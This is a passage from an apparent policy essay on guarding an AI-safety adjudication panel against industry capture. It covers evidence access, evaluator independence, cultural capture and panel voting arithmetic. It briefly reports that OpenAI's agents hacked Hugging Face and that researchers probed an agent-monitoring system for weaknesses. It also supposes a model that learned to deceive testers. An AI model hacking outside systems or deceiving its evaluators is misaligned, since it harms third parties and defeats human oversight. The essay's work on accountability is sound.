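The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so better information would not have solved everything. The case does not show that delegation always fails, since American airlines had built up an excellent safety record while the FAA was delegating much of its work. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and banned them from interfering with employees who act for the agency. The next year Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed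 to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

AI developers do their own fact-finding with even less supervision. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they have chosen.

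### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, gives the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. It is the most detailed public account of how an outside investigation of a frontier developer works.

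The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises instead of the two originally planned for the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and later to supply fuller records, because METR had noted that the earlier set was incomplete. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

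OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. For instance, METR's private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

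These terms gave OpenAI a lot of influence over what the public learned, but that influence had useful limits. The report states on its front page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on those conclusions without seeing the missing passages. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data when they asked for it, which a company determined to hide information would have avoided.

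The choice of scope is harder to correct with a statement of this kind. Suppose the panel wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken a promise to contain its agents. The earlier incidents might show that the company already knew of the danger, and its later response might show whether it had kept its promise after that. Investigators who reported honestly on everything inside the agreed dates could still miss both. An adjudicator should therefore set the scope itself and be able to widen it when the evidence points to relevant events outside it.

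### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

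Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to the sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Stan also notes that Reuters had seen a contract that let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, and that some developers were already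 using it.

The two replies describe different powers. Removing secrets from a report may weaken the evidence for its conclusion, but readers still learn what the evaluator concluded, which they may not if the company can refuse to approve the report. Anthropic's exception for new firms is therefore more worrying than OpenAI's redactions, although OpenAI could achieve much the same effect if it could call almost anything a secret. New firms also have the greatest need for a developer's goodwill to get established.

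Evaluators have worked under stricter terms. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether criminals could make its gpt-oss model more dangerous, a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval. The review was narrow, and METR's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and safety advisers. Ten months later, OpenAI's right over the Hugging Face report covered only non-public information.

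Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. This is considerably better than six days of access with a scope the company had set.

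In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article in the online journal Just Security, the international lawyer Evelyn Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. For a body that must decide on breaches, meaningful oversight depends on more than the right to publish. Six people with employee-like access can see a great deal, but Anthropic chose them, and like other outside evaluators they cannot declare a breach.

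### What trade secrecy justifies

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence from the public. Records of a biological-weapons test might help someone build a weapon. Details of how a company trained a model, or how much computing power it used, could save a rival years of work. Anthropic cites both concerns as reasons to rely on evaluators who see confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions. A rule that forced developers to publish everything would also encourage them to write less down.

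Sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator also risks a leak. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds the secrets of several leading developers is an attractive target, and it may have a much smaller security budget than they do.

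Reuters reported that the companies were especially worried about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That could prevent theft, but it could also discourage staff from speaking frankly and show the company which evidence the evaluators found suspicious. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would spread a small group of experts more thinly and make each of them depend more on a single developer.

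The more basic difficulty is that a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, the training method that gives a company its main advantage over rivals might also be the reason its model learned to deceive testers. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Secrecy also makes a developer's silence weaker evidence of a breach. If 80% of compliant developers hold a record that clears them, but a quarter of those would rather stay silent than reveal it, only 60% of compliant developers will produce one. The chance that a silent developer is in breach then falls from 68% to 52%. A developer in breach can also cite secrecy, and the panel cannot distinguish it from a compliant one.

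Confidential hearings remove most of a developer's excuse for withholding evidence as secret. Courts regularly let judges and a few approved experts examine trade secrets that the public never sees, and the panel could do the same. A claim of secrecy could then justify leaving a record out of the published verdict, but never withholding it from the judges. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team might see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise for the auditors any information too sensitive to share even in this way. That would work only if the auditors could check the system, since a developer that controlled it could shape the summary.

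Somebody must still decide what the public can read. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic risk report, shows one workable approach. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had affected its conclusions. The panel could adopt this practice and send disputes about redactions to an independent official with no stake in keeping the material secret or in the panel's verdict.

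### The fear of losing access

An evaluator with full editorial control may still soften a report if it hopes to be invited back. The developer can simply invite a different evaluator next time, which is an ordinary decision, unlike threatening a lawsuit or a smear campaign.

The pressure to soften a report may be strongest on people who care most about safety. Suppose access to a developer lets an evaluator find two serious problems a year, which the developer then fixes. A harsh report would get one more problem fixed now but raise the chance of losing the next five years of access by 20 percentage points. On average, this would mean one more fix now and two fewer later, so a conscientious evaluator might tone the report down. Generous donors and a ban on shareholdings would not change this calculation.

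METR has been unusually open about the problem. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers to study serious incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Guaranteeing METR access to OpenAI would not fully remove the concern, which was partly about other investigations.

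The footnote is better evidence of this pressure than an outsider's suspicion, but it does not show that METR softened any particular finding. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard on independence, offers no remedy for the pressure. Nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so a rule requiring them to disclose that hope would do little to distinguish one evaluator from another.

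Developers sometimes refuse access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Evaluators elsewhere could see that even a government institute had no guaranteed access, though a refusal is not necessarily a punishment for criticism.

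Some evidence also suggests that criticism need not end a relationship. In October 2026, after the Hugging Face investigation, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. But a company can benefit from learning about weaknesses in its defences, whereas it gains nothing from a report that it broke a promise and should lose $1 billion.

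The panel could remove much of the pressure by making access a condition of the bond. The developer would agree in advance to admit any evaluator the panel assigned, and would forfeit part of the money if it refused. It could not drop an evaluator for writing a harsh report. The developer could still decline to renew the bond when the agreement ended, so the agreement should last for many years and require access to evidence about events during its term even after it expires.

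### How much an outside audit can establish

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear to readers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more widely at risks across the organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

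When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, METR's confidence that the results were not misleading rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly check whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they did.

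A low-level audit is better evidence of a breach than of compliance. A developer is unlikely to forge a record that incriminates itself, so a damning test score is strong evidence wherever an auditor finds it. A clean result is weaker evidence because the developer may have hidden something. Suppose 30% of developers are in breach, half of those could deceive a level 1 auditor, and every compliant developer passes. A developer that passed would still have an 18% chance of being in breach. If a level 2 audit caught 80% of breaches, that chance would fall to 8%. The panel should therefore ask what a clean audit could have missed before accepting it as a defence.

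Clean results also go out of date, as the Council on Foreign Relations article warned. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

Evaluators also need infrastructure to run their tests, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over this infrastructure from the authority to design an evaluation. In documents from twelve African AI evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025, they found that evaluators who had authority over the design but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. In three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing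 tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

None of the twelve projects was an audit of a frontier developer, partly because of how Adan and colleagues define independence. They count evaluators as independent only if they can keep working, and criticise a model, without risking their access to infrastructure. People who do not control that infrastructure will rarely meet this standard. The distinction still identifies a weakness in arrangements that appear independent. For example, METR could choose how to analyse the OpenAI transcripts, but it used OpenAI's data and relied on free credit to use OpenAI's models.

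A panel that wanted to rerun a disputed test would need a copy of the model and computers that the developer could not switch off. Developers will not want to send their most valuable asset to an outside body, and its theft would also be a serious danger. The custodian of the bond could instead hold a sealed copy in a secure data centre, and the panel could open that copy only after an allegation had passed a preliminary review. The levy could pay for the computing power. If the developer refused to deposit the copy, or had deleted the version that the employee complained about, the panel would know that evidence was missing and who was responsible.

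## Shared outlook, status and friendship

A panel that has every record it needs must still interpret them. Suppose a developer promised "adequate" protection against people using its model to make biological weapons, and its safeguards stopped 97 of 100 dangerous test requests. A judge who trained alongside the developer's scientists, admires their work and meets them at every conference may think 97 is plainly enough because they think so. This can happen even if nobody has paid her and she doesn't want a job with the company.

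Cultural capture is influence that works through shared identity, status or relationships, without any exchange of favours. *Cultural Capture Among Regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) argues that in established democracies the threat of capture usually comes more from these social processes than from bribery and other financial means.

### Identity, status and relationships

The theory comes from the legal scholar James Kwak. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he asks why American regulators generally adopted the banks' positions in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. Many officials may have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. But others disputed this at the time, and Kwak proposes three mechanisms that could have helped the belief spread among regulators.

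The first influence is group identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when they were put in it by chance. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, were assigned to platoons at random and still trusted their own platoon more than others. Bank regulators station staff inside the largest banks, where it is easy to start feeling like part of the bank. In 2010, when a team setting up a new consumer-protection agency visited one such bank, an executive introduced himself to somebody he took for a visitor. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The METR team with employee-like access at Anthropic is in a similar position, so the arrangement that gives evaluators the best evidence may also expose them most to this influence.

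Status can also sway people who don't identify with the industry. In one experiment, people received better offers in a bargaining game after researchers labelled them "stars", supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and famous economists supported their theories. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between that model and an old rule that everyone knew was crude. Someone judging an AI safety commitment might face a similar choice if the scientist defending a test result had invented the test. Some deference to such a person is reasonable, but people with status often receive more than their knowledge of the question justifies.

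Kwak's remaining mechanism is relationships, which make it harder to act against someone you will meet again next week. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind her were, since they could watch her work. Colleagues who rarely shared a shift with her had no such effect. Large companies can afford to keep meeting their regulators. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90% of the agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months.

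Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the industry's representatives and know them socially, when the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and when the issues are technically complex. Frontier AI fits this description closely. Kwak also expects industries to rely on cultural capture more when the law blocks bribery and similar inducements. A panel that had banned gifts, shareholdings and job offers would therefore still need a defence against it. Its effect may also last longer than that of a bribe. A judge who has adopted the developer's view because respected people hold it has no reason to reconsider when a better offer arrives, as a bribed judge might.

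### Persuasion, ideology and cognitive capture

A judge who changes her mind because of a good argument has not been captured, even if the argument came from a friend. One check is whether the same argument would have persuaded her if it had come from a stranger. Suppose the developer's chief scientist sends the panel a memo explaining why a test overstated a model's danger. If the judge would have accepted an identical memo from an unknown engineer, its reasoning persuaded her. If she would have sent the engineer's memo back with questions, the scientist's standing or friendship helped persuade her. The panel could apply a rough version of this check by removing names from technical submissions, although specialists would often guess who wrote them.

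Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from conviction. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the difficult part of writing the theory was separating it from "plain old ideology". A judge may have believed for years that the dangers of AI are exaggerated or, like many effective altruists, that they are grave. If no developer helped to form that belief or to get her appointed because of it, her votes are not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to have acted. Kwak accepts that cultural capture will not always meet that definition.

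The economist Willem Buiter had already used the phrase "cognitive regulatory capture" in 2008 for officials who absorb an industry's aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". Kwak's mechanisms suggest how this happens. They can also affect a single vote without changing anyone's worldview. For example, a judge might distrust AI companies in general and still find it painful to declare that an old colleague's team broke its promise.

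### Easy to allege and hard to prove

The main objection to the theory is that almost any lenient decision fits it. A regulator always has several reasons for a decision, and nobody collects data on social ties, such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes this problem but offers one case in which he thinks the influence is visible.

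When the SEC investigated Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS, SEC lawyer James Kidney wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. The head of the team wrote in an email about "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for securities defendants in general, whom the official saw as people like himself. Kidney had warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people they were investigating. But Kwak says he cannot judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. If the case was weak, that was a good reason not to bring it, whatever the officials felt about bankers.

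British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments, on an enormous scale. In *The limits of regulatory capture*, Heims (2025) traced the regulator's decisions and concluded that capture alone could not explain them. The explanation also had to include blind spots within the organisation and the regulator's concern for its own reputation. To diagnose capture in an AI panel, critics would need similar evidence about how it reached a verdict, not just evidence that a judge and a developer's scientist were friends.

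### Experts who knew which side had hired them

Experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can choose at random who feels attached to whom. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk posed by sex offenders, based on their files. All scored the same files, but half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence.

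Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers did little to create this belief. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes, claimed to represent one side and explained that side's view. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution then scored offenders about three points higher on a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits than those who thought they worked for the defense. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should have produced such a gap in fewer than 3%.

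When the experts later saw their results, they tended to see other kinds of expert as the ones vulnerable to bias. Experts in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

Later studies have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Judges on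 a panel could likewise reach similar conclusions but emphasise different facts in their written reasons.

### Biased valuations that people believed

A forensic expert might slant a report to please a client without believing it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether bias also affects what people privately believe.

In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors considered five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

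In another experiment, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. After giving their client a report, they privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their client, although doing so could only lose them money. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' estimate. A judge who sincerely tries to correct for her sympathies may therefore correct far too little.

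The results give less support to Kwak's idea about relationships. In a third experiment, some advisers never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. The conversation made no significant difference to the advisers' bias. A short chat is very different from a ten-year friendship, but the result is a reason not to assume that every social contact corrupts judgement.

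Both sets of experiments show that a brief attachment to one side can change professional judgements when the standard leaves room for interpretation, but they cannot show what happens to a regulator over years. The participants also had clients who wanted a particular answer, and some of the forensic experts may have hoped for more work from the lawyer. Someone who judges AI safety commitments is supposed to have no client. Her sympathy for a developer might be weaker than loyalty to a client, or years of contact might make it stronger.

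The evidence on working regulators is closer to Kwak's subject but weaker on causation. *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial regulators. Those who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the industry, and supervisors who identified with it performed worse. This link was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity. A survey cannot rule out that poor supervisors came to identify with the industry because they avoided conflict with it. Later work by Veltrop and colleagues, which combined an experiment with a survey, also linked identification with the industry to lenient supervision.

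A shared outlook can also arise from who volunteers. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would work on death-penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. Another 20% would take no such cases, and they were also more opposed than those who would work for anyone. Similarly, researchers who most distrust AI companies may refuse to work inside them, leaving evaluation to people who are more comfortable there.

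### What "adequate" leaves open

Safety frameworks often use words that leave this kind of room for judgment. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. California's law requires developers to explain how they review the "adequacy" of their protections before releasing a model, but does not specify how much protection is adequate.

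Suppose a developer promises "adequate" safeguards, and reasonable readers would set the standard anywhere between 95 and 99 dangerous requests stopped out of 100. If the safeguards stop 60, the developer has broken its promise on any of these readings, and a friendly judge would have to ignore the evidence to clear it. But if they stop 97, an honest judge could rule either way. Her sympathies can then decide the case even if she misreads nothing, and she may not notice their influence.

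Whether a risk has been "substantially mitigated" also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a certain attack from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, and safeguards lower it to 4 in 1,000. That removes two-thirds of the added risk, which sounds substantial, but the attack is still four times as likely as it would be without the model. The developer's engineers, who spent months reducing the risk, will naturally think of the two-thirds reduction, and so may a judge who used to do the same work.

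Judges may also interpret a vague word to mean whatever the industry normally does. Kwak cites the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who thought the SEC had grown so used to how markets worked that it felt little pressure to reform them. If every developer's safeguards stopped about 90 requests in 100, a judge from the field might regard 90 as adequate because she had never seen anything better.

### Why a shared shift can do more damage than a bribe

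A panel of five protects against one bad judge because the other four can outvote her. It gives less protection against an influence that reaches all five. Suppose a developer really has broken its commitment, and each judge recognises this with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least three vote for a breach is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each of the five judges has an 80% chance of voting for a breach, the panel finds the breach 94% of the time. If the developer bribes one judge, three of the other four must vote for a breach, and the panel's chance of finding it falls to 82%. If the developer bribes no one, but a shared outlook lowers every judge's chance to 60%, the panel finds the breach only 68% of the time. With $18.5 billion at stake, the bribe is worth about $2.3 billion to the developer and the shared outlook about $4.8 billion.

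A fall of 20 percentage points is a large effect to assume. The auditors' approval rates differed by only 8 points. If each judge's chance of finding a breach fell by 8 points, the panel would still find 86% of breaches, more than it would with one bought vote. A shared outlook does about as much damage as one bought vote when it lowers each judge's chance by 11 points.

Adding judges helps much more against bribery than against a shared outlook. With eleven judges instead of five, a panel with one bought vote would find 97% of true breaches, while a panel whose shared outlook had lowered each judge's chance of recognising a breach to 60% would find 75%. If the shared outlook pushed that chance below 50%, adding judges would make the panel worse. At 45%, a panel of five would find 41% of breaches and a panel of eleven would find 37%.

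These figures assume that the judges still make their mistakes independently. If shared training made all five always vote the same way, they would find a breach 80% of the time, as often as one judge alone.

### Rotating inspectors

Moving investigators between developers every year or two would give them less time to become attached to one company. Knowing that they would soon leave should also weaken their wish to stay on good terms with its staff. The case for rotation rests mostly on this reasoning. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the audits were still badly wrong. However, the auditors there also depended on the plants for money.

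The main drawback of rotating investigators is lost knowledge. If it takes four months to learn how a developer runs its tests, an investigator who moves every year spends a third of her time learning, and one who moves every three years spends a ninth. A new investigator may also accept a misleading explanation that her predecessor would have questioned. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve some knowledge, but those who stay could pass on their attitudes too. Rotation also spreads each developer's secrets among more people, which developers already worry about.

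Three years at one company would be a sensible limit for investigators who work inside it, with a shorter limit for the team's leader. Rotation separates investigators from the friends they have made at a company, but it does little about an outlook that the whole field shares. An investigator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still works among people with much the same training and assumptions.

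### Mixed panels

Including judges from other fields deals with that problem more directly. Suppose a panel has three members from AI, whose shared outlook has lowered their chance of recognising a breach to 60%, and two aviation-safety engineers, who still have an 80% chance. The panel then finds 82% of breaches, compared with 68% for a panel of five AI specialists. But if the engineers knew so little about AI that they recognised a breach only half the time, the figure would fall to 61%. They might also see breaches where there were none. A mixed panel therefore needs technical advisers whom the developer did not choose, and time and money to train its outsiders.

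The outsiders must also be willing to disagree with people of higher standing in the field. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly and, as Kwak notes, the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. Outsiders on a panel would at least have votes. They should write down their provisional views before they hear from the specialists, so that they do not adopt the specialists' opinion out of deference.

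Letting developers fill some seats on a mixed panel and their critics fill others would be a mistake. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave international arbitrators an imaginary case and told some of them that one party had appointed them. Those arbitrators were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay the costs of the case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, which reports results from 266 participants. Opposing appointees might cancel each other out, but the remaining judges would then decide every close case. A public body could instead choose the judges from nominations by all sides and not tell each judge who nominated them, although a judge with well-known views could probably guess.

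Kwak also suggests appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The evidence for this kind of remedy is mixed. In one experiment that Kwak cites, people playing opposing sides in a lawsuit lost their self-serving bias after listing the weaknesses in their own case. But Otzipka and Volbert found no significant benefit from making experts compare rival explanations in a structured table. A devil's advocate would cost little, so the panel could try one, but it should not replace judges with different backgrounds.

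### Commitments written as measurable tests

Judges have less to interpret in a promise to hold back any model that scores above 60 on a named test than in a promise of adequate protection. Murrie and colleagues' results suggest that precision of this kind reduces bias but does not remove it. When their experts used a second, more structured instrument that needed less personal judgement, the difference between the sides was smaller, but a large gap in the prosecution's favour still appeared in 18% to 20% of pairs.

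Judgement can also shift from scoring to interpreting the score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who used a version of the same instrument. Experts who usually worked for the defence preferred to report the chance of reoffending within five years, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten years, which gives a higher figure. Testers of an AI model might likewise choose between reporting its average score over twenty runs, say 57, and the score on its worst run, say 63. The commitment should therefore state in advance how many runs to make, which tools the testers may use and which result counts.

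A developer can keep a precise promise and still release a model that is dangerous in a way the test does not measure. A vague promise to provide adequate protection at least covers dangers nobody foresaw. It would be better for developers to make both kinds of promise, and for the panel to publish, before any case arises, examples of what it would count as adequate. The panel would then set the standard without knowing which developer it would help. But every developer would want that standard to be loose, so the panel should also consult people outside the industry when it writes the examples.

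## Which channels most threaten a body that can find a breach

A panel that judges AI developers has limited money and staff, so its designers have to decide which channels of capture to guard against first. Two studies have collected evidence on how often the AI industry uses each channel. Both cover government policymaking, so their results may not hold for judging cases.

### Evidence from interviews and news reports

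Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. They found the experts through lists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with varied backgrounds. Most of those invited were in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

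Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying in 13. Influence through academics came up in ten, and information management, which includes withholding facts or releasing them selectively, in nine. Status came up in seven, as did influence over the media, while donations and gifts came up in four. The revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, public relations and influence over private bodies such as auditors each came up in three to six. Procedural obstruction and flooding officials with information came up in only one interview each, and private threats in none.

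These figures show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much harm it does. Most interviewees did not believe industry had captured US AI policy. The table also had no separate entry for choosing or paying an adjudicator, so the counts cannot rank those channels.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 of the articles at random from a pool of 100 that a group of experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading the law.

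The method of selection made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles collected by the experts, who had been looking for articles about capture, but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Journalists also tend to report what they can see, and a test record that a company has hidden cannot appear in a news story until somebody finds it.

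The mechanisms were hard to identify even in published articles. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the disagreements were about whether a company had ignored a law or interpreted it in its own favour. A panel would have to make the same distinction when judging a company against its safety framework. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and under Carpenter and Moss's definition, evading a law counts as capture only if it steers a public decision-maker.

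### Why the ranking may differ for judging cases

Several of the channels experts mentioned most would matter less to a panel. One interviewee said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, but a judge can refuse private meetings. A developer mostly sets the agenda when it writes its own safety framework, before the panel has a case. Threats, which nobody mentioned, could matter more, because a judge's vote can cost one identifiable company $1 billion.

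Interviewees said relatively little about enforcement, probably because no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, according to Wei and colleagues. The most relevant comment was about Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. The interviewee said technology companies had sometimes broken existing rules for about ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. This suggests that information dependence is a serious problem for enforcement, but it is one person's account of a different industry. Other interviewees expected the revolving door to matter more once AI rules took effect.

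A newer study gives some reason to worry less about companies flooding officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. It found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But it left out attached reports, which are one way to overwhelm an agency. Also, anyone can send evidence to a public consultation, whereas the evidence of a breach is mostly on the developer's computers.

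### The channels compared

No study has ranked the channels of capture for a body that judges AI safety commitments, so the comparison must draw on what is known about each one. Four things matter most about a channel: which step of a case it affects, whether it requires wrongdoing, whether outsiders can see it, and whether a known remedy works.

| Channel | Step it mainly affects | Needs wrongdoing? | Can outsiders see it? | Does a remedy work? |
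|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of evidence** | Evidence | No, though hiding records may be illegal | Rarely | Probably, if the developer must keep records and grant access |
| **Choice of judges** | All | No | Yes, if the rules are public | Yes, limits on striking names helped in securities arbitration |
| **Pay** | Evidence, when developers pay evaluators | No | Usually | Yes, for pollution auditors in Gujarat |
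| **Future jobs** | Declaration | No | Only after the move | Uncertain, and bans may deter good candidates |
| **Shared outlook** | Interpretation | No | Barely | Partly, through mixed panels and precise commitments |
| **Political pressure** | All, through budget and mandate | No | Partly | Uncertain |
| **Threats** | Declaration | Not always, since a lawsuit is legal | Sometimes | In theory |
| **Bribes** | Any | Yes | Rarely | In theory, by rewarding evidence and dividing the work |

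Bribery is the only channel that always requires someone to break the rules, so a panel that relied on an ethics code and the criminal law would be open to most of the others. The choice of defence also depends on what outsiders can see. They can object to a biased appointment before the judge hears a case, but not to a missing document they have never heard of.

### A chain of three steps

Because the bond is a fixed sum, the outcome depends on only three steps: evidence, interpretation and declaration. If e, i and d are the chances of success at each step, given success at the steps before it, then the chance that the panel declares a true breach is

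P = e × i × d.

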